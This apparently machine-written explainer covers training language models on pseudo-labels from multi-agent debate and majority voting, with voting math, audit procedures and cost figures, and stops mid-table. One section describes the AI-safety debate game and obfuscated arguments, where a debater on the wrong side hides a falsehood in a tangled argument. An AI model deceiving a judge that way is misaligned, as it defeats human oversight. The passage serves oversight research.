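# Multi-agent debate and majority voting as sources of labels for self-generated training data

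## Background: training a model on labels it makes itself

Large language models learn first by predicting text, and then by further training on examples of the behaviour their developers want. Where a question has a definite answer, this second stage normally uses a ground-truth label, which is a known correct answer from outside the model. Multi-agent debate and majority voting replace it with a pseudo-label, an answer that models produce and that is treated as correct during training. In both methods, several copies of a model answer the same problem. In a debate, they also read one another's solutions and answer again. The answer most of them give becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains on its own solutions according to whether they reached that answer.

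Most experiments with this procedure have used open models of roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial systems, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. These questions usually have known correct answers, which the experimenters keep out of training and use afterward to evaluate the model.

### Why do without correct answers

The plainest reason to train a model on labels it makes itself is cost. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), a trade-press report. Lawyers are among the more expensive annotators, and majority voting rarely settles a legal judgement, so the figure is a better guide to the price of expertise than to what voting could save. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and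 colleagues (2026) argue more generally that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale. They also warn that human feedback may add little once a model comes close to human ability in a field. That may matter for the strongest systems, but it hardly limits a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics.

New or specialised domains may have neither labelled data nor a reliable verifier (an outside check, often a program, that tells right answers from wrong ones), as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A developer could ask a stronger model to write the labels. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, object that the model being trained then cannot surpass the stronger one, that running a large model over a training set is expensive, and that legal restrictions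 often prevent doing so with commercial models. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the difficulty of obtaining labels the "supervision bottleneck". They report early gains from training without labels, but also limits on how far it scales.

### Why a vote can teach the model that cast it

The case for training a model on its own answers starts with the fact that those answers vary. A language model produces its output a piece at a time and normally picks each piece partly at random, so it can reach different answers to the same problem. The full text it writes on the way to an answer, together with the answer, is a reasoning trace. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called self-consistency, which samples many traces for each problem and takes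 the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This is a majority vote in a loose sense, because the winning answer needs more votes than any other but doesn't need more than half of them. The share of samples that give the winning answer is the agreement rate.

Majority voting should work because correct reasoning, even by different routes, arrives at one answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. The results mostly supported this, though the size of the gain varied. With 40 traces sampled per problem, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The lower figure came from greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single trace and always chooses the likeliest next piece of text. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, PaLM-540B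 gained only 1.7 points. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, which is still far too inaccurate to provide useful labels. The method also needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or lettered options, so that a program can count which ones match.

PaLM gets 56.5% with one trace and 74.4% with a vote over forty, so on many problems it can already reach the right answer but does not do so reliably. The vote picks out traces worth imitating, and training on them should bring the accuracy of a single attempt closer to that of the forty-trace vote. The process uses no outside knowledge of the answers and only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. If most traces make the same mistake, perhaps because the problem is easy to misread, the vote picks that mistake and training makes it more common.

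Later the same year, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used voting to train a model in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, also with a 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They sampled 32 traces for each training question and found the most common answer, which they describe as "not necessarily a correct answer". They then trained the model further on every trace that reached that answer, which raised its accuracy on several benchmarks. They relate their work to self-training, an older method in which a classifier labels unlabelled data and then learns from these pseudo-labels. They also cite closely related work by Zelikman and colleagues, who trained a model on reasoning it wrote itself but used ground-truth labels to decide which reasoning to keep.

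### Letting the samples read each other

In a plain vote, the model generates each sample without seeing the others. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) added an exchange between samples in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent, meaning one running copy of a model, first answers alone. It then receives the other agents' traces in its prompt (its peer context) and is asked to update its answer. The exchange can run for several rounds, and later work generally takes a majority vote over the last one. Du and colleagues drew on *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's account of intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts. They mainly used three agents and two rounds, to save computation. Subramaniam and colleagues use the same setup, as do Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent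 Debate*.

A vote can only choose among the answers already given, while debate can produce a new one. Du and colleagues report cases in which every agent started out wrong and the group finished on the correct answer. They also suggest that debates could supply training data and so create a loop of self-improvement. Subramaniam and colleagues, including Du, built such a loop in 2025. They ran debates and paired each problem with the majority answer from the last round to form what they call a "ground truth" dataset. They put the term in quotation marks themselves, which is appropriate because the majority answer can be wrong.

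### Debate before a judge

In AI safety, "debate" more often refers to a different method, the zero-sum game between two agents proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is meant to let people supervise systems whose answers they could not check unaided.

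Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point he or she can settle, rather than survey every destination. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

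The evidence since then is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the improvement named in its title, but its review of earlier work cites an experiment where debate did not make judges more accurate. It also describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the debater on the wrong side makes an argument so long and tangled that the opponent cannot find a short rebuttal.

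In a judged debate, the verdict comes from outside the debaters, and each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. When the debaters vote on the verdict instead, the procedure does not reward an agent for finding a fault, and if two of three agents share a mistake, their wrong answer becomes the verdict. Du and colleagues also observed that their agents were rather "agreeable". Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of debate. Samanta and colleagues, for example, cite both Irving's game and Du's method as frameworks that make use of consensus, although Irving's game does not need consensus.

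### One problem from start to finish

Two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other, one at 18 miles per hour and the other at 12. How far has the first one ridden when they meet? The gap closes at 30 miles per hour, so they meet after an hour and a half, and the first cyclist has ridden 27 miles.

Samanta and colleagues gave this problem to a small model and printed its response. The model calculated the closing speed correctly but added the miles ridden to the gap instead of subtracting them. The resulting equation, 45 + 30t = 45, gave a meeting time of zero. The model wrote that this made no sense, started again, and hit its length limit before reaching an answer.

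Now suppose three copies of a model get the problem, and the third makes the same mistake but stops at zero and answers "0 miles".

| Agent | First answer, and the route to it | Answer after reading the others | Kind of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27: closing speed of 30, so 1.5 hours, and 18 × 1.5 = 27 | 27 | Majority |
| 2 | 27: the speeds are as 3 to 2, so the first cyclist covers three-fifths of 45 | 27 | Majority |
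| 3 | 0: 45 + 30t = 45, so t = 0 | 0 | Minority |

In the second round, each agent's prompt contains the other two traces, with an instruction, in the wording used by Samanta and colleagues, to treat them as "additional advice". Agent 3 might now see that the gap shrinks as the cyclists ride and change its answer, but in this example it does not. The agents vote two to one for 27, so the agreement rate is two-thirds and 27 becomes the pseudo-label without anyone checking an answer key. The last-round traces that end in 27 are majority traces, and the one that ends in 0 is a minority trace.

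The second round changed nothing in this case, but it can change the label from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Samanta and colleagues give two examples of debates that began with three different answers, so a plain vote would have had no winner. One problem asked for the price of an $80 jacket and $50 trousers at 20% off. The agents answered $156, $104 and $74, and after reading each other's responses, the two that were wrong switched to the correct $104. The other problem asked for the latest time a couple could leave home for an 8 pm flight, given an hour's journey and a check-in two hours before departure. The agents answered 7 pm, 9 pm and the correct 5 pm. The agent that had said 7 pm then switched to 9 pm, an hour after take-off, and 9 pm won the vote. The agent with the right answer explained the others' mistake only in the final round, too late for them to read it.

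Once the traces are sorted into two groups, there are several ways to train on them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen traces, so it would use those from agents 1 and 2 and discard agent 3's. Preference training also uses the rejected trace. It makes the model more likely to produce preferred traces and less likely to produce rejected ones. One form of it, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs pairs. The cyclist problem would yield two, with agent 1's trace preferred to agent 3's in one and agent 2's preferred to agent 3's in the other. If agent 3 had changed its answer to 27, there would have been no rejected trace and so no pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual traces, each marked as good or bad, so it could still have learned from the three good ones.

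Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new traces during training and receives a score for each. To use it, Samanta and colleagues keep the debate's answer, 27, and each agent's second-round prompt, which contains the other agents' first traces. Suppose the model writes eight new traces for one of those prompts and six of them end in 27. Those six score 1, the other two score 0, and the group's average is 0.75. Training then makes each trace more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below that average. If all eight had ended in 27, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the same one-or-zero score on unlabelled test problems, but with a plain vote instead of a debate.

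All of these methods run the same way when the vote is wrong. In another debate that Samanta and colleagues print, the agents must work out how far a driver can go on a full tank of 12 gallons if she has covered 100 miles on 4 gallons of petrol. One agent calculated 25 miles to the gallon and correctly answered 300. The other two answered 48, which became the label. SFT on that debate would discard the only correct trace, and preference training would push the model away from it. The sorted data contain no sign of the error, because the vote is two to one, as it was in the debate about the cyclists.

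## How often a majority vote is right, and how to check it

The sorted traces do not show which labels are wrong, so a developer has to estimate the error rate another way. If the samples are independent, the developer can predict the accuracy of a vote from the accuracy of a single sample. That prediction is only part of the estimate, and someone also has to check some of the labels against correct answers.

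### Voting between two answers

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and each sample independently gives the right one with probability p. With an odd number of samples, m, the vote is right whenever more than half of them are. The probability of that is

P = Σ C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k), summed over every whole number k from (m + 1)/2 to m,

where k is the number of right samples and C(m, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the m they are.

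If three independent samples are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one sample. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the same sum is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, so the vote is right less often than one sample. Larger votes are more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

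| Samples in the vote | Vote right, if each sample is right 60% of the time | Vote right, if each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 41 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

The left-hand case is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they decide independently, and each picks one of exactly two options. Samples from one model on one problem are equally competent and independent, because each is a separate draw from the same distribution. The other two assumptions may not hold, since whether the samples are more often right than wrong depends on the problem, and a mathematics problem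 rarely has only two possible answers.

### More than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a majority vote can be right even if most samples are wrong. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. In a typical set of ten samples, the right option gets four votes and the others get two each, so it wins with less than half the votes. Votes over fewer samples are less reliable. If a random draw breaks ties, the vote is right 44.8% of the time with three samples, 50.9% with five and 59.9% with nine.

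For larger votes there is a convenient bound from Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. Let u be the probability of the right answer, v the probability of the commonest wrong one, and n the number of possible answers. As long as u is larger than v, a vote over m samples goes wrong with probability at most

(n − 1) × (1 − (√u − √v)²)^m.

For the question above, with m = 100, this is about 9%, so a vote over 100 samples gives the right answer at least 91% of the time.

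The 40% matters less than the right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer, which Li and Long call the vote margin. Suppose the model still gives the right option 40% of the time, but now gives one wrong option 45% of the time and splits the rest between the other two. The margin is negative, so drawing more samples makes the wrong option more likely to win. Li and Long prove that the chance of recovering the right answer then shrinks exponentially, as the chance of error did when the margin was positive.

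A small vote may not show which of these situations it came from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which eight responses produce five different answers, with one, three, one, two and one votes. The answer with three votes is wrong and the answer with two is right. The paper weights each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, which selects the right answer in this example. But a lead of one vote in eight could easily be an accident of sampling, and resampling alone might have reversed it. The model might equally prefer the wrong answer, in which case resampling would only confirm the mistake.

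### What more samples can fix

The answer a model would give most often if someone sampled it without limit is its population majority. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the reliability of majority-vote labels, use this idea to split the error of a vote into two parts. They call the first population-majority bias, B, which is 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. The other is finite-rollout variation, V ("rollout" being another word for a sampled trace). V is the probability that a vote over m samples misses the population majority. With two possible answers, the probability that the label is wrong is

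error = B + (1 − 2B)V.

If the population majority is right, B is 0 and the error is V, because the label is wrong only when the sample majority differs from the population majority. If the population majority is wrong, B is 1 and the error is 1 − V, because the label can then be right only when the two majorities differ.

More samples make V smaller. Wang and colleagues bound it by

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²).

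The bound is loose. At p = 0.6 and m = 101, it allows an error of 13%, while the exact figure is about 2%. It is still useful for showing how the number of samples needed grows as p approaches one-half. Getting the bound below 5% takes 10 samples when p is 0.9, 150 when p is 0.6 and nearly 3,750 when p is 0.52. Halving the distance between p and one-half quadruples the number of samples needed, because the bound depends on the square of that distance.

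A set of problems can include some where voting helps and others where it hurts. Suppose a model is given 100 two-answer problems and is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30. Majority voting over three samples gives about 56 correct labels, voting over 21 gives about 63, and voting over 101 gives about 69. The gain comes entirely from the 70 problems, because extra votes on the other 30 make the wrong answer more likely to win. More samples therefore can't raise the expected total above 70, the number of problems the model tends to get right.

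That ceiling can be low. Li and Long sampled nine traces for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and compared the votes with the answer key. The winning answer was wrong on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For both models, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. On most of the remaining failures, it never appeared, so no method of counting the votes could have selected it. Li and Long cut traces off at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), so some of these failures may be unfinished solutions rather than mistaken ones.

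To test the effect of sample size, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, with 16, 32 or 64 samples per vote. With more samples, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fluctuated less during training, as expected when V is smaller. Their training method makes more cautious updates where the vote is close, which limits the harm from V but does not affect B. They say that B is generally impossible to detect without outside information. A model that always makes the same mistake produces unanimous votes, just as a model that is always right does.

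For the same reason, it makes little sense to take the same large number of samples for every problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the votes have converged. It averaged 19.8 samples per question, compared with 50 for the full procedure, and had the same error rate. But that error rate was 60.3%, so most of the labels were wrong with either procedure.

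### After the agents have read each other

The voting formula holds only if, for a given problem, one sample's answer gives no information about another's. The first round of a debate meets this condition, but the second does not because each agent's prompt includes the other agents' traces.

Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of being right in the first round, on a problem with two possible answers. By the formula, a first-round vote is right 64.8% of the time. The agents then read one another's answers and debate until they all agree. If agents with the right answer always persuade the others, the debate fails only when all three start out wrong, so it ends on the right answer 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time. If agents with the wrong answer always persuade the others, it succeeds only when all three start out right, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. If everyone copies the first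 agent, the figure is 60%. First-round accuracy and final agreement are the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to predict how often the final vote is right, which depends on who persuades whom.

A statistical correction covers the simpler case in which agents merely tend to be right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between any two votes, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones, then by the formula in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) N agents are worth about

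N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents count as one and a half, and a hundred count as just under two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the same limit in terms of variance: the share of correct votes keeps varying from case to case however many agents join. Reading is not the only source of such correlation. It also appears across a set of problems if some are harder than others for every agent, or if different models share the same errors.

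A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the voters' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, they would all be wrong about once in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Because these panels are synthetic, the figures do not estimate how often a real debate ends in a unanimous error, but they do show that it is unsafe to treat three agreeing agents as three separate confirmations.

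### How well agreement tracks correctness

The arithmetic cannot predict how accurate a debate's labels are, so their accuracy has to be measured. Samanta and colleagues checked 2,226 agent responses to 742 problems, pooled over several models and datasets, against the known answers. Responses that matched the majority were correct 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%, a gap of about 40 percentage points. They also sorted the responses by the model's confidence, measured by the probability the model gave to its own text. High-confidence responses were correct 51.5% of the time and low-confidence ones 33.2%, a gap of only 18 points. The vote also gave a usable preference signal in 70.5% of examples, compared with 35.2% for confidence.

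The 68.0% is the accuracy of the majority traces, not of the labels. With three agents, a unanimous debate contributes three majority traces, while a two-to-one debate contributes two. If unanimous labels are right more often, as one would expect, counting traces somewhat overstates the accuracy of the labels. More than a quarter of the minority traces, which a training method would discard or penalise, also reach the correct answer.

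Other work has measured whether accuracy rises steadily with the agreement rate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports the most favourable results. It tested nine open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on up to five datasets each, for 36 combinations of model and dataset. For each question, the model gave one answer and then 100 more, and agreement was the share of the 100 that matched the first. Agreement would be perfectly calibrated if answers with 80% agreement were right 80% of the time, and so on along the scale. The average gap from that ideal was 3.7 percentage points on mathematics and 14.4 points on general question answering. A randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 84% of the time.

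With fewer samples, agreement still tracks accuracy, but less precisely. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with agreement among ten samples, though with a systematic bias and an average gap of 9.3 points. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) treats the correlation between agreement and accuracy as a built-in advantage of voting.

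Samanta and colleagues report still higher correlations between consistency and accuracy, averaging 0.975 when they limited responses to 256 tokens and about 0.92 when they did not. The limit probably accounts for part of the correlation, because a response cut off before reaching an answer can neither agree with the others nor be right, which lowers both consistency and accuracy.

Agreement is a much weaker guide on harder questions. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's 2025 gpt-4.1 models, 50 for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority (1 is a perfect match) was between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME and between 0.20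 and 0.38 on GPQA. The largest model, gpt-4.1, had the highest average agreement on GPQA, at 89%, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. A smaller check on three later Claude models gave a mixed result. When at least 80% of ten samples agreed, the answer was still wrong in 20% to 43% of cases, depending on the model.

Many of the errors recurred when other participants sampled the same question, which is how population-majority bias appears in practice. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 35% of them. Shuffling the options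 between samples seems an easy precaution for multiple-choice problems, because a preference for the letter C would then spread votes over several answers instead of giving one answer the majority.

The way wrong answers are distributed can explain the difference between these studies. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) expresses this as a condition. If no single wrong answer ever takes more than 1/L of the wrong samples, it can't take more than 1/L of all samples either, so any answer whose true share is above 1/L must be right. If mistakes always spread evenly over three alternatives, an answer with a true share above one-third must be right. If they all fall on one alternative, L is 1, and even a nearly unanimous answer could be wrong. Arithmetic slips in a long calculation tend to produce many different wrong answers, whereas misleading wording or a four-option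 question with only one plausible wrong option concentrates mistakes on a single answer.

Calculating L requires knowing which answers are wrong, so Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on problems with answer keys and applying the resulting threshold to problems without them. For the vision models they tested on charts, the median L among problems with a wrong majority was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at roughly 67% to 75%. But half of those problems had an L below the median, so a threshold based on the median would still let many wrong labels through.

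### What an agreement threshold gains and loses

A common response is to keep only the labels with high agreement. The table shows the rough effect, calculated from Ding's GPQA results, of keeping only labels on which at least 80% of the 50 samples agreed.

| Model | Labels right before the threshold | Share of labels kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
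| gpt-4.1-mini | 51% | 67% | 57% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The gain is worthwhile for gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning. Out of 100 questions, the threshold keeps 59 labels, about 42 of them right, and discards 41, about 16 of them right. The threshold does very little for gpt-4.1, where it discards 23 labels, about 8 of them right, and leaves 77 that are barely more accurate than the original set. A stricter threshold can't help gpt-4.1 much, because its votes often agree strongly even when the majority answer is wrong.

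An agreement threshold mostly discards problems the model finds hard, and a correct label on one of those would teach it more than another label on a problem it already solves nine times in ten. How many problems this affects depends on the model and the dataset. Wang and colleagues sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model 32 times on each of 83 AMC problems, and agreement ranged from nearly unanimous to badly fragmented. A high threshold on such a set would leave fewer wrong labels but noticeably easier problems.

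Agreement thresholds are less precise when a vote has few samples. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the observed agreement rate overstates the true share of the leading answer on average, because its lead is partly due to chance. In the earlier example, where the right option had a true share of 40% and the others 20% each, three samples give an average agreement rate of 58%. Three samples can also only produce agreement rates of one-third, two-thirds or one, so with three agents the only threshold stricter than a simple majority is unanimity.

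Even a unanimous vote is modest evidence that an answer is right. If three independent samples on a two-answer problem are each right 60% of the time, they all agree on 28% of votes, and those unanimous votes are right 77% of the time. Two-to-one votes are right 60% of the time. If each sample is right 40% of the time, unanimous votes are just as common but are wrong 77% of the time.

Requiring unanimity also conflicts with some training methods. Unanimous debates yield no pairs for DPO, so a developer who keeps only those labels for accuracy will have no DPO training data. GRPO can still train the model if its new traces disagree, but disagreement is less likely on questions where the debate was unanimous.

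### Ties and answers a program cannot read

An odd number of voters prevents ties only when there are two possible answers. In the four-option example, three independent samples all differ 34% of the time, and picking one at random is then right only 29% of the time. Discarding these ties raises label accuracy from 44.8% to 53.0% but removes about a third of the problems. Ties are less common with more samples. With nine traces per problem, Li and Long found the right answer tied for the lead on 1.0% of MATH-500 problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 2.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

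Khanbayov and Kurban settle ties by taking whichever tied answer appeared first. This rule is repeatable, and it is harmless if the order is arbitrary. In a debate the order might not be arbitrary. If the first agent always has a stronger prompt or a different model, the rule gives that agent a casting vote. Drawing more samples until one answer leads is better when computing time allows, and dropping the problem is usually better than labelling it at random.

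A program has to extract a final answer from each trace and decide which answers are the same before it can count votes. If it treats "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" as different answers, it can split a unanimous vote three ways. Zollo and colleagues left three of their nine models out of the free-form question-answering tests because those models did not follow the required format well enough for a program to find their answers reliably.

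Traces with no readable answer should count toward the total but never win the vote. Suppose three of eight samples answer 12, one answers 15 and four are cut off before answering. If the program ignores the four, 12 wins with an agreement rate of 75%, which is too high for a problem on which half the traces failed. If it keeps them in the total, 12 wins with 37.5%. If it records the failures as a shared answer such as "none", then "none" wins, and training will reward the model for not finishing. Ding counts an unreadable answer as incorrect, which is right when measuring accuracy.

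The prompt, the program that reads the answers and the rule for ties all affect the labels. Li and Long include them in the definition of the procedure under test, so any accuracy figure applies only to that exact combination. A developer who improves the answer-reading program after an audit needs a new audit.

### Checking 200 labels by hand

Suppose a developer has run three-agent debates on 10,000 problems and has no answer key. An audit starts with a random sample of, say, 200 problems. A person who knows the subject works out each answer, preferably before seeing what the agents chose, and then compares it with the label. If 150 labels are right, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

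1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.060,

or 6 percentage points either way. The developer can report that between 69% and 81% of the labels are probably right, which is 6,900 to 8,100 of the 10,000. Halving the margin to 3 points would take 800 checks.

The person checking can be wrong, and so can published answer keys. Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled. On one of these, the official answer is B, but all four models in a comparison chose D. It is worth having a second person recheck the labels marked wrong where the agents were unanimous, since mistakes in the checking are most likely there. The same person should also recheck some of the labels marked right, to catch mistakes in both directions.

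The next step is to split the sample by agreement rate. The numbers below are invented, but they add up to the same 150 out of 200.

| Vote | Labels checked | Right | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to none | 120 | 102 | 85% | 6 points |
| Two to one | 80 | 48 | 60% | 11 points |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 75% | 6 points |

The relevant accuracy is that of the labels a training method uses, which differs between methods. SFT on every majority trace would use three traces from each unanimous debate and two from each split one, for a total of 520 traces in this sample, of which 402 (77%) end in the right answer. DPO can use only the 80 split debates, where the majority is right 60% of the time, so the preferred trace has the wrong answer in 40% of its pairs. Reporting the 75% accuracy across all debates would overstate the accuracy of DPO's labels, because DPO leaves out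 the unanimous debates, which make up most of the sample.

Keeping only the problems with a unanimous vote would raise label accuracy from 75% to 85%, but it would discard 40% of the problems, including 48 of the 150 with correct labels.

The margin for the split debates is wide because the audit checked only 80 of them. If the developer plans to train on split debates, the audit should check more of them. Narrowing the margin to 6 points takes about 256 checks. If the audit includes extra split debates, the developer has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the full set to calculate overall accuracy. In this example, overall accuracy is 0.6 times the accuracy of the unanimous labels plus 0.4 times the accuracy of the split ones.

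The margins assume that the developer chose the procedure before looking at the results. In practice, people try several prompts, vote sizes and thresholds, and keep whichever scores best. Li and Long measured how this affects the error bars. They took 25 ways of sampling and voting with gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, repeatedly picked the best on 150 labelled problems, and calculated a standard 95% upper limit on its error rate. The limit should fail about 5% of the time. For procedures chosen in advance, its average failure rate was between 4.2% and 6.8% across their experiments. For the winner of the 25, it failed 22.5% of the time, because a procedure can win partly by being lucky on the 150 problems.

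The simplest protection is to choose the procedure on one set of checked labels and report its accuracy on a fresh set. Li and Long also derive an upper limit on the error rate that holds even when the same labels are used for both steps, but it is looser. In a comparison of four vote sizes on 659 GSM8K problems, the chosen size had an error rate of 3.9% and a guaranteed upper limit of 10.9%.

An audit also applies only to the model that cast the votes. After training on its own labels, the model will vote differently on the next batch, and its agreement rate may rise without any gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues observed this in one of their runs. A developer therefore needs a new hand-checked sample for each round of training.

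## Running the debate: agents, rounds and prompts

The label accuracy measured in an audit depends on how many agents the developer used in the debate, how often the agents revised their answers, what they read and which models they ran on.

### From first answers to final vote

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) make labels for reinforcement learning with debates much like those of Du and colleagues, but add a stopping rule. If all the first answers match, the debate ends and the shared answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the agents reread their own and each other's solutions and revise their answers until they agree or have revised five times. If they still disagree, the majority answer becomes the label.

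Papers count rounds differently. Subramaniam and colleagues run two rounds, the independent answers and one revision, while Srivastava and colleagues call the independent answers round 0 and count only the revisions.

A debate needs agents that can disagree, so copies of one model need some randomness in their sampling, which the temperature setting controls. At temperature zero, the model uses greedy decoding, so identical agents write identical traces. Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, therefore never disagreed at temperature zero, and they scored 64.0% on GSM8K. At temperature 1 they scored 75.1%, though some of that gain comes from the vote itself, since a vote among three identical traces adds nothing to a single trace. The same change lowered the accuracy of the weaker Qwen2.5-0.5B from 47.3% to 36.1%.

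Hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o at that setting on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of the questions.

### What the exchange costs

A debate with three agents and two rounds takes six generations, and the second-round prompts are longer. Suppose a problem is 100 tokens long and each trace is 300. In the first round, the three agents read 300 tokens in total and write 900. In the second, each agent reads the problem and all three traces, including its own, so together they read 3,000 tokens and write another 900. Six independent samples would also write 1,800 tokens, but would read only 600 instead of 3,300. Reading a token is usually faster than writing one, because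 a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its output one token at a time.

The number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents on the same problem would read 31,000 tokens in the second round to write 3,000. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this in *The Cost of Consensus* with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers. Even with each peer's reasoning cut to 140 tokens, the third-round prompts averaged 15,812 tokens per problem, compared with 3,060 when each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others'. The agents wrote about the same amount in both cases.

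Stopping the debate once all agents agree saves much of this computation when the model is good at the task. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, three copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.22 rounds of revision on GSM8K, or about 3.7 generations per problem out of a possible 18. Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 1.87 rounds on GSM-Plus, a harder set based on GSM8K, or about 8.6 generations per problem.

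Even when agents debate only the questions they disagree on, those debates can account for much of the token use. Hao and colleagues held a second round only where the first answers differed, on about a fifth of the questions, and average use doubled from 3,500 to 7,019 tokens per question. The second round therefore added roughly 16,500 tokens for each question debated.

### How many agents, and how many revisions

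Srivastava and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to seven and concluded that three agents achieved 85% to 95% of the largest gain. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model and problems | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 62.8 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
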